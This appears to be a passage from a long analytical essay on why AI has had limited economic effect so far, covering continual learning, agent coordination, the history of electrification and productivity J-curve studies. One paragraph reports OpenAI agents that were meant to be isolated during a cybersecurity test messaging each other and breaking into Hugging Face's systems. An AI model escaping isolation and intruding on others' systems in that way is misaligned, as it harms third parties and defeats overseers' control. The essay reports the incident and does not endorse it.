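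Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, agreed with Patel that massive automation of office work was unlikely without further progress, but mostly because he thought weaknesses other than the inability to learn on the job held the models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match what a software engineer does in three hours, usually because they were poor at working through many steps or got confused. People learn little on the job in three hours, so a lack of such learning can't explain those failures. Models have improved a great deal in these areas since, so his objection may have been stronger in 2025 than it is now.

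Greenblatt also denied that human learning differs in kind from reinforcement learning. In his view, people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models can be trained the same way, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suspected that somebody would one day find a trick to remove the limitation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expected AI to speed up AI research, so he gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. These replies may well be right about the future, but they don't help the case for today's models, because the improvements they predict wouldn't happen if AI development stopped now.

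### The immigrant argument

Patel returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that AI has had little economic effect outside programming because the models lack the abilities needed to produce broad economic value. He called the common explanation, that any technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

He took his main argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that highly skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that AGI would be able to do whatever they do. Patel added that an AI worker should be even easier to bring in, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers also can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but they would know what to expect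 from another copy of a proven model. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel concluded that if models were like people, firms would be adopting them extremely fast.

The argument is strong against the claim that today's models already match human employees and that companies only need to reorganise to use them. An accounts department doesn't rebuild its ledger for a new bookkeeper from abroad. She finds out where things are and asks when she gets stuck. If engineers have to spend a year preparing the department before an agent can do the same work, the agent lacks an ability that she has.

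Patel's reply is weaker when the obstacle is permission. The bookkeeper benefits from institutions already set up for people, including employment contracts, references, managers who know how to supervise a person, and laws that settle who is liable for her mistakes. An agent with all her abilities would still face auditors who want a human signature. Skilled immigrants face similar obstacles. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait a long time for a licence, but the delay isn't evidence that she can't operate.

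The argument also assumes that an AI system has to resemble an employee to be valuable. Another respondent to Patel, whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Rohit, asked whether transforming the economy requires humanlike labour, or whether firms could redesign workflows around the labour that models provide. Factories took decades to make the most of electric motors, which were nothing like workers. Mowshowitz likewise expected people to build around what the models can do rather than give up when the models don't fit jobs designed for humans. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that today's models aren't drop-in replacements for employees, but it doesn't show that they would never transform the economy.

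### Training skills one at a time

In his December essay, Patel also points out that the laboratories pay companies to build reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks such as browsing the web or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares building these environments to the older expert systems, into which specialists programmed their reasoning directly.

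A laboratory could expect its models to learn on the job in five years and still want to sell a good spreadsheet agent next quarter, so its spending is weak evidence of what it believes. Bricken and Douglas's argument doesn't require AGI. They openly rely on training skills one at a time, so whether they are right depends on the cost of training each skill.

Patel gives evidence for this in his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which describes companies that recruit Word specialists to convert old documents into polished files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice. The suppliers of this data earn billions of dollars a year. Patel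 estimates that a person has encountered about 200 million tokens, or pieces of words, by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Some skills are harder still to train. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that models have improved so slowly at using ordinary computer programs because tasks such as placing an order, though easy to check, are not readily "grindable". A task is grindable if thousands of copies of the model can practise it at once in identical conditions. Engineers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software to repair, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that practised on its checkout page. Laboratories therefore have to build replicas of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour.

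Whether it is worth training a model in an office skill depends on how many workers share that skill. Suppose the training costs $5 million and each worker who uses the skill earns $60,000 and spends 1% of their time on it, which is worth $600 a year. If a million people share the skill, automating it saves $600 million a year and repays the cost in days. If only six laboratory technicians share it, automation saves $3,600 a year and would take about 1,400 years to repay the cost.

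Patel illustrates the second sort of skill with a story from a dinner. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a lab could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because every lab prepares its slides differently and next week's small task will be different. He thinks most jobs consist of perhaps a hundred such judgements a day.

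Bricken and Douglas are probably right about tasks that millions of people do in nearly the same way, and Patel about tasks peculiar to one workplace. The economic effect depends heavily on how office hours divide between the two, which Patel does not measure, and just as much on the cost of tailoring a model to a task. If Mowshowitz is right that stored examples and a little extra training are enough, a skilled person might adapt a model to the six technicians' task in 40 hours. At $100 an hour that would cost $4,000, which the savings would repay in little more than a year if the task stayed the same.

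### What revenue can measure

Patel's last argument in the December essay is that firms would gladly spend trillions of dollars on models as capable as knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions a year. He wrote that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too small because the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

Four orders of magnitude overstates the gap between AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of roughly $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, an illustrative figure within Patel's range, their wages were a thousand times as large, or three orders of magnitude. By the autumn of 2026 the two companies' combined annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year, was around $135 billion. Axios reported close to $70 billion for OpenAI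 and Reuters reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic, both relying on unnamed sources. On those figures wages were about 220 times as large as revenue, so the gap had shrunk by most of an order of magnitude within a year.

Even the correct ratio is weaker evidence about ability than Patel suggests, because revenue depends on price. A firm might be willing to pay $60,000 for a model that replaced a clerk, but it won't have to if three companies sell equally good ones. If models did all knowledge work at 1% of its current cost, the laboratories would earn $300 billion a year, a little over twice their annual rate of $135 billion in autumn 2026. That $135 billion could therefore come from 0.45% of knowledge work at full human wages or from 45% of it at 1% of those wages. Hardly anyone thinks AI does 45% of office work, but that judgment rests on observing offices, not on the laboratories'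 revenue.

Revenue growth, like growth in use, reflects both better models and wider adoption. Revenue rose about four and a half times in roughly nine months. In December 2025, Patel expected the models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. If the reports are right, revenue is growing faster than he expected.

Patel also conceded that if somebody had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers kept removing what he had thought was the last obstacle, and each time he found that work required more than he had realised. He expects this to happen again with continual learning. So he may be right that today's models can't replace office workers but wrong about the most important thing they lack.

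### Memory in 2026, and whether Patel changed his mind

In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that it would count as progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. The features available in 2026 were mostly better ways to keep notes. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes large collections of text files from which software picks passages to insert into the model's context when they seem relevant. Claude's memory often picks irrelevant passages, so Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question relates to the user's job search. Anthropic also offers Claude Tag, an agent that works for a whole team in Slack and takes instructions from several people.

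Some people think that notes and long contexts will be enough, and in his June 2026 essay Patel sets out the laboratories' case for this fairly. Employers often say that a new hire isn't productive for six months, but a model whose context window could hold those six months wouldn't need to change its weights. Patel's figures suggest that this isn't far-fetched. He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, so six months of full-time work comes to around two million words. But the estimate ignores everything on the screen that isn't text, and video fills a context window much faster than words do. Holding the material in context is also different from learning from it.

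Changing a model's weights after release is also difficult because training a network on new material tends to make it lose abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes him naming continual learning, better memory and longer context windows as likely ones. Hassabis therefore agrees with Patel that something is missing, though he expects to find it soon.

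In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from November 2026, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A year earlier, he had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. But his view of existing models has not changed. He calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, and says that the models' poor learning still impairs their productivity.

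The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more doubtful about the future. He had earlier disputed Patel's account of continual learning, treating it as more a problem of memory than of training. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, October 2026), he agreed that models would be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that AI research depends on. He expected this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, faster engineering alone may not produce a model that learns as people do.

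### Competence and coordination

Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind identify a different missing ability, the ability to work with others, which they call "coordination". They published an essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, through the DeepMind Institute in October 2026, and the formal model behind it in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). Tests of AI usually examine one agent at a time, but firms do most of the economy's work, and a firm's output depends on how well its members work together as well as on their individual skill at tasks, which Imas and colleagues call "competence".

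Imas and colleagues give an example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Since a product needs both skills, a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, which stays low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and so has a competence of 5, although nobody in it is good at both. They call this mosaic intelligence.

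Coordination decides how large a firm can usefully become. If a firm has m workers, competence L and average coordination c, then

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term rises as workers divide up the work, but it soon levels off. When coordination, c, is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information whenever they hand work over. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. The best firm has six people when c is 0.75, and between 16 and 17 when c is 0.9. When c is 1 or above, there is no peak. Competence doesn't affect the best size, so workers who are twice as competent produce twice as much in a firm of the same size.

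The coordinators score only 1 at both coding and writing, and would rank last on a test of individual skill. But their coordination score is 0.97. Adding one to each team raises the best team size from six to seven and makes everyone else more productive. Coordinators earn 2.41 in the market, more than three times the 0.70 they could earn alone.

Imas and colleagues then add AI agents that firms can copy without limit at the cost of the computing power. When the AI matches the average person in competence and coordination, all fourteen people keep their jobs, because mixed teams of coders and writers still outperform identical copies of one average worker. But the extra output lowers prices, and specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. Imas, writing about the work in November 2026, expects AI to affect wages before employment. If the AI becomes better than every person at both tasks but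 its coordination doesn't improve, an AI firm still works best with about seven copies. Once AI coordination passes 1, output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows, and in a large enough market a single AI firm takes over.

People could lose their jobs well before that. In a version of their model where workers refuse wages below the cost of running an AI agent, Imas and colleagues keep the AI's task skills at 4, below the human team's 5, and raise only its coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, so an economy could show little sign of a large change until shortly before it happens. When the AI's skills improve instead, a firm that already mixes people and AI lets its specialists go gradually.

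Imas and colleagues argue that today's agents coordinate poorly. They cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Those studies tested older models, but there is some more recent evidence. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together, and that agents trained as a group tend to end up working separately.

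The evidence from that summer is harder to interpret. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown, because the agents acted on false beliefs about the test instead of doing their assigned tasks. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* treats it as an advance in how coherently large groups of agents can act. Both readings seem fair, since the agents cooperated impressively but on something nobody wanted. An employer needs agents that can cooperate and also follow instructions.

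Poor coordination between agents may partly be the problem Patel describes. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of a model could outdo human colleagues because each copy can pass its complete working state to another. But when Claude Code condensed Patel's session, it was in effect handing work to its own successor, and the reason for the optimisation got lost. An agent that loses information this way will also have trouble briefing many copies of itself. Engineers could improve such handovers with shared files and better procedures without a new model, so integration may close some of the coordination gap. If good teamwork needs new training instead, as Brown's remark suggests, a world with no new models would have to do without it.

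The DeepMind team say that their framework helps explain why rapid gains in ability have brought so little economic change, but it can't rule out slow adoption as the reason. They call their results scenarios rather than forecasts, and they chose the numbers in the example for illustration. More importantly, every firm in the model immediately adopts the best available arrangement of people and machines, which a real firm may need years to find. Any lack of change in the model's economy therefore has to come from what the AI can't do.

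## Electric motors and office computers: gains that took decades

Patel calls it "cope" to blame AI's small economic effect on the time that any technology takes to spread. The best-known evidence for that explanation is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why office computers had done so little for productivity. He pointed out that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900. About twenty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

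### From one large motor to hundreds of small ones

A steam-powered factory ran on a single engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history that David drew on, describes how the engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines and passed through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

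The first manufacturers to buy electric motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers installed motors in the basement next to the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working, and factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

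The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. With the shafts gone, managers could place machines in the order of the work and move them when that order changed. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that firms could alter one department without stopping the rest and build single-storey factories with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to hold up the shafting.

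At an engineering meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to electrify, so their figures are probably on the high side. But they agreed that the gain did not come from saving power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the belts.

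### Why the surge came in the 1920s

By Devine's figures, electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery rose from 25% in 1909 to 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Productivity growth increased sharply only after 1919. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

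Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Many owned steam-powered plants that still worked and were not worth scrapping. Those who added group drive often left the old equipment in place, so they had more capital without much more output. Cheap power from the utilities became widely available only after about 1914. Unit drive also took skill to apply, and in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending manufacturers motors and supplying the engineering work for free. Some firms waited much longer, and one shoe factory in Maine used line shafts until 1962.

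Electricity was only one cause of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just as new factories made this easier. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online digest of David's paper, reports that he statistically linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

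Countries that electrified later did it faster. David and Wright cite the economic historian Ryoshin Minami, who found that Japan, using borrowed technology, had electrified further than the United States by 1930. British factories had essentially caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Much of the American delay was therefore time spent working out how to use the motors, which later countries could skip. If the same holds for AI, the first firm to run an accounts department with agents may need many years, but its imitators may need far fewer.

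The surge was also modest compared with the transformation some people expect from AI. Total factor productivity across the private economy rose about 22% over the 1920s, or 2% a year. That was an excellent decade, but the gain was much closer in size to the internet's than to an industrial revolution's.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. In 1990 David answered that it was too early to be disappointed. Intel had introduced its memory chip in 1969 and its microprocessor in 1970, so those inventions were as old in 1990 as Edison's lamp and power stations had been in 1900.

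Ten years later, David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, described an office version of group drive. Firms had kept their mainframes and added personal computers, many of which served as little more than terminals. Staff produced better-looking reports and slides, but the organisation of work hardly changed. Output per hour in American business grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996.

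Growth then picked up to around 2% a year by the end of the 1990s. When David was writing, most academic economists still thought it too early to tell whether the change would last. Later research credited computers with much of the upturn. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) summarises this work and notes that the upturn coincided with heavy spending on reorganisation and training. In a 2000 study, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that firms gained more from information technology if they also decentralised their decisions than if they only bought the technology. But well-run firms may be better at both using technology and decentralising, so the comparison can't prove that reorganising caused the whole difference.

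The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation, that computers were still a small part of the economy. He calculated that computers and software added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. On this view, firms mainly needed more computers. David replied that this could not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed. Both may be partly right, and the dispute matters for AI because it is much easier for a firm to buy more of a technology than to reorganize its work around it.

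### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they write that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species.

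Their argument depends on separating stages that people tend to treat as one. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan classes language models as an invention and a code editor built on them as an innovation, meaning a product that people can use. Diffusion begins with early adoption, as when individuals make simple apps with AI, and ends with adaptation, when people and institutions change what they do. A laboratory can release a better model in months, but a hospital or a bank changes its procedures only as fast as its staff, managers and regulators allow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag by decades where mistakes are dangerous or the consequences are serious.

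*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the thesis in September 2025. It argues that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system. It also argues that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed three main points on which forecasters disagree: how quickly AI will spread, whether current methods can reach AGI, and how quickly capabilities will grow.

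Critics doubt that the past is a good guide to AI's effects. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that these effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

AI differs from electricity in two ways that could shorten the lag. First, customers need no new wiring or buildings, because office workers can use AI over the internet on computers they already have. A factory owner in 1905 might have waited twenty years for a building to wear out, while an accounts department can try an AI agent right away. Second, AI can do some of the work of integrating itself, which an electric motor could not. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a ledger, turn old emails into a manual and test its own work on last year's invoices. Patel takes this argument further by comparing AI to skilled immigrants, who settle into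 a new firm without any rebuilding.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first point by distinguishing access from integration. Opening a chatbot is like installing the motor in the basement, which takes an afternoon, and most of the gain comes from what is done afterwards. The second point is harder to dismiss, because writing software was a large part of the cost of earlier office systems. But even with cheaper programming, people with authority still have to decide questions of permission and blame. It seems reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, especially in new firms with no old procedures to replace, but not to expect the organisational part of the lag to disappear.

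Old procedures may be even harder to replace than old buildings. According to the digest of his 1990 paper, David noted that a firm's information systems don't physically wear out, so firms never have to redesign them just because they are old. David (1989) had already warned that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it very literally. By 2000 he could show that computers and small electric motors had spread at almost the same rate, about 26% a year by his measures, but he warned that such matches were probably coincidences.

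David also distinguished between saying that it was too early to be disappointed and predicting that a surge must come. The distinction matters for the adoption camp because a technology that will bring large gains after a reorganisation can look the same for twenty years as one that never will. The electric motor is famous because it did bring them, so anyone who reasons from it has picked a known success. Slow adoption of AI is therefore consistent with large gains later but isn't evidence for them.

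### The motors were improving too

Almost everything about electric power improved during the forty years, so this history is not a clean case of a frozen technology. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888 that was smaller, cheaper and free of sparks, but its speed was hard to vary. In 1901, manufacturers still did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Steam turbines meanwhile made large power stations much cheaper to run. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year in the decade after 1892, then by 6.8% a year until 1912, and then by 10% a year until 1920, when it was about a fifth of its 1892 level.

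Nobody knows how productive American factories would have become with the motors of 1895. But not all of these improvements correspond to better AI models. Cheaper power is like cheaper computing, and lathes built for motors are like better harnesses. Neither cheaper computing nor better harnesses depend on new models. Better motors are the closest match to better models, and their history gives the adoption camp some support. Devine reports that reliable motors of useful size were on sale from 1885 and that a few manufacturers had put one on each machine before 1900. Their competitors mainly lacked cheap current, suitable machines and a new building.

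Those early motors also did their one job dependably. A mill owner did not have to pay someone to check that the shaft was turning, while a firm that uses AI for invoices often has to pay someone to check them. The precedent is therefore most useful for work that today's models already do reliably, where the remaining obstacles resemble those that kept the shafts in place. It is much less useful for work in which the models themselves make mistakes.

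Continual improvement can also delay the gains. David argued that the constant stream of new software in the 1990s kept users from settling into efficient routines, and he expected the time they lost to adjusting and "futzing around" to keep holding back productivity. If AI models stopped changing, firms could settle into routines for using them.

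## The productivity J-curve and its test on American manufacturers

While a factory owner replaced shafts with motors, or a bank reorganised around computers, the staff did a lot of work that no customer paid for. Economists who measure productivity count the hours spent on such work but mostly miss what it produces. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents a formal model of this omission, which offers a reason why a powerful technology can seem to leave productivity unchanged, or even reduce it, for years.

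When a firm buys a lathe, statisticians record an asset, but when it spends the same money on retraining staff and rewriting procedures, they mostly record only a cost, even though the results will be useful for years. Economists call spending on things like training and procedures intangible investment. While the firm is making the investment, official figures include the workers' time but leave out what they are making, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the new procedures help the firm produce more, and the figures include the extra goods but leave out the procedures as an input, so productivity looks higher than it is. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

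### When the error changes sign

Economists normally calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its share of the total cost. Adding intangible capital to the calculation, with prices held constant, gives the error in the official figure:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (sU/Y) × g_U − (qJ/Y) × g_J

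Y is measured output, and both growth rates on the left are proportions of Y. U is the stock of intangible capital and s is what each unit of it earns in a year, so sU is the stock's yearly contribution to production. J is the amount of new intangible capital that firms make in the year and q is its price, so qJ is the value of that hidden output. g_U and g_J are the growth rates of the stock and of the new investment.

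The error is negative while the second term is larger than the first. It turns positive when the yearly increase in the stock's contribution exceeds the yearly increase in new investment. Because only increases matter, a firm that spends the same amount on redesign every year has a g_J of zero, and its spending, however large, no longer lowers its measured growth. Once the stock also stops growing, the official growth rate is correct, even though the hidden investment continues.

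A hypothetical firm with 100 workers sells 100 units a year. It buys a new system and assigns ten workers to redesign its processes for two years, during which sales fall to 90 units a year. The ten then return to their old jobs and sales reach 115. The firm gave up 20 units of sales for the redesign, and an investor who put 20 units into something similar would expect a return of 25%, or five units a year.

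| Stage | Sales | Hidden output | Hidden input | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each year of redesign | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After | 115 | 0 | 5 | 1.15 | 1.095 |

During the redesign, the workers are as productive as before, but a tenth of their work goes into developing a new way of working. Afterwards, the firm makes 115 units from 105 units of input, so its true productivity is about 9.5% higher than before the redesign, although officially measured productivity is 15% higher. In the first year after the redesign, measured productivity rises by 28% from its level during the redesign. Of the 25 extra units sold that year, ten come from the workers who went back to their old jobs, five are the return on the redesign, and only the other ten are a gain in productivity.

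Suppose instead that the new processes turn out to be useless and the firm abandons them. Sales were 90 in both years of redesign, as in the successful firm, but true productivity was also 0.90 because the ten workers made nothing of value. No one could tell the two firms apart from those two years' sales figures alone.

### Finding hidden capital in share prices

Statisticians can't add up intangible capital directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from the stock market. Suppose a firm buys a million dollars' worth of computers and trains specialists to use them. The training isn't on its balance sheet, but investors expect it to earn money. If, across many firms, each million dollars of computers goes with, say, three million dollars of market value, the extra two million is an estimate of the training and other hidden assets.

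The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applies this method to American data on computer hardware and software. It estimates that by the end of 2017, TFP was 15.9% higher than official measures showed. This adjustment is very large, but it accumulated over many years, so it doesn't mean that productivity was growing 15.9% faster. It also concerns the computer age as a whole rather than AI.

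In the example, the true level is above the measured one only while the firm is still investing. So a true level that far above the official one in 2017 suggests that American firms were still putting more into the hidden side of computing than they were getting out of it, nearly half a century after Intel introduced the microprocessor. The 2018 version describes the effects of software as "substantial and ongoing". Perhaps firms take that long to adapt, or perhaps, as David argued of the 1990s, new software keeps arriving before they have adapted to the old.

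The method probably overstates intangible capital in some firms. A company's shares may be expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and either could show up in the regression as the value of well-trained staff. The model also assumes that the hidden investment is worth what it cost. That may be reasonable across the whole stock market over several decades, but is much less certain for a single firm's AI project.

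### AI on the factory floor

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson tested the idea on individual businesses, using confidential Census Bureau data on American manufacturers. The data included a mandatory 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants and records of about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017. They could also follow those firms' growth from 2017 to 2021.

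The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and it asked about machine vision, speech recognition, self-driving vehicles inside the plant, and robots guided by AI, rather than AI that writes text. It also asked about uses such as scheduling production, checking quality, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and forecasting sales. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. When managers were asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, cost was the most common answer, at 43%, followed by the lack of a suitable use, at 28%. Only 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or industry standards.

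McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used, and measured differences in standard deviations, a common unit for the typical spread between plants. Plants with more AI produced more, but they were also larger and had more machinery, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for size and industry. When they also adjusted for the value of each plant's buildings and equipment, TFP was 1.33% lower for each extra standard deviation of AI use. This loss is small and only just statistically significant, but it is surprising because one would expect better-run plants to adopt new technology first, which would make AI look better than it was.

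They also compared each firm's performance in 2017 with its own in 2012, assuming that no firm used AI in 2012 because hardly any manufacturers did. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with sales 2.6% lower and productivity about 2% lower than expected from the firm's own record. This method accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as consistently good management, but not for problems that began during those five years. For example, a firm that was losing customers might have turned to AI as a remedy.

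### The 44% estimate

The study's most dramatic figure, a 44% fall in TFP, needs careful interpretation. To separate the effect of AI from the reasons for adopting it, McElheran and colleagues looked for an instrument, something that makes a plant more likely to use AI but affects its productivity in no other way. They used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise at the plant had held them back. About 12% said it had. Plants whose managers didn't say this used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and had about 6% lower output per worker.

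If AI use is the only reason for that 6% gap, then a standard deviation of extra AI, about twelve times as much, would cut output per worker by more than half and TFP by 44%. It would also cost the average plant about $11 million a year, roughly all its profit. Multiplying by twelve also enlarges any error in the assumption.

The assumption could plausibly be wrong, because a manager will probably name missing expertise only after thinking seriously about AI, and managers who do that may run better plants. The other 88% would then look worse for reasons that have nothing to do with using AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for problems of this kind in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. Managers' answers didn't predict AI use in either group, so if the method is sound, they shouldn't predict productivity either. They didn't, which supports the method,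 but both estimates are imprecise enough that a gap of 6% remains barely possible.

The 44% loss estimated by McElheran and colleagues applies to about 3% of the plants in the sample, those that would not have used much AI had their managers seen a gap in skills, and not to a typical manufacturer. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised, so their AI systems probably had poor data to learn from. Plants whose managers said that AI was widely used showed no loss. In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues described their results as "causal evidence" of a J-curve. In their December draft, which is marked as preliminary, they dropped the phrase from the abstract and treated the 44% estimate as one piece in a "collage of evidence". It seems fairly safe to say that early AI use often went with lower productivity, since every method pointed that way, but the size of the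 loss is very uncertain.

### How much came back

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the following four years, which is consistent with the right-hand side of the J. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by 0.8%, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5%. Sales grew by about 0.5% and sales per worker by about 0.3%.

These gains are evidence of a change in direction, but they are small compared with the losses. An average firm that had lost 2% of its productivity by 2017 and regained 0.3% by 2021 would need more than twenty years at that pace to recover fully. The recovery may speed up, as the J-curve predicts, but the data end too early to show whether it does. The records also don't show when firms adopted AI, so we can't tell how long the dip lasted.

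Selection bias probably makes the recovery look stronger than it was, too. The growth figures cover only firms still in business in 2021, so they leave out any manufacturer that closed because of a failed AI project. Firms that were planning to expand may also have been more willing to try AI, and would have grown without it. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects could be "less rosy" than their estimates.

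### Why older plants lost most

The average loss varied widely with firm age. In the firm records, each doubling of a firm's age made the effect of AI on productivity about two percentage points worse. Based on the published coefficients, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years, but a loss of about 2% at 25 years and 4% at 50. Younger firms also did better afterwards. Young firms with plans to enter new markets seem to have had little or no dip, while many older ones had a dip and recovered only slightly.

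In the plant survey, McElheran and colleagues again used the managers' answers as the instrument and found a 68% loss of TFP in plants at least 25 years old and no detectable loss in younger ones. The 68% is as doubtful as the 44%, but the contrast between old and young plants matches the separate data on firms.

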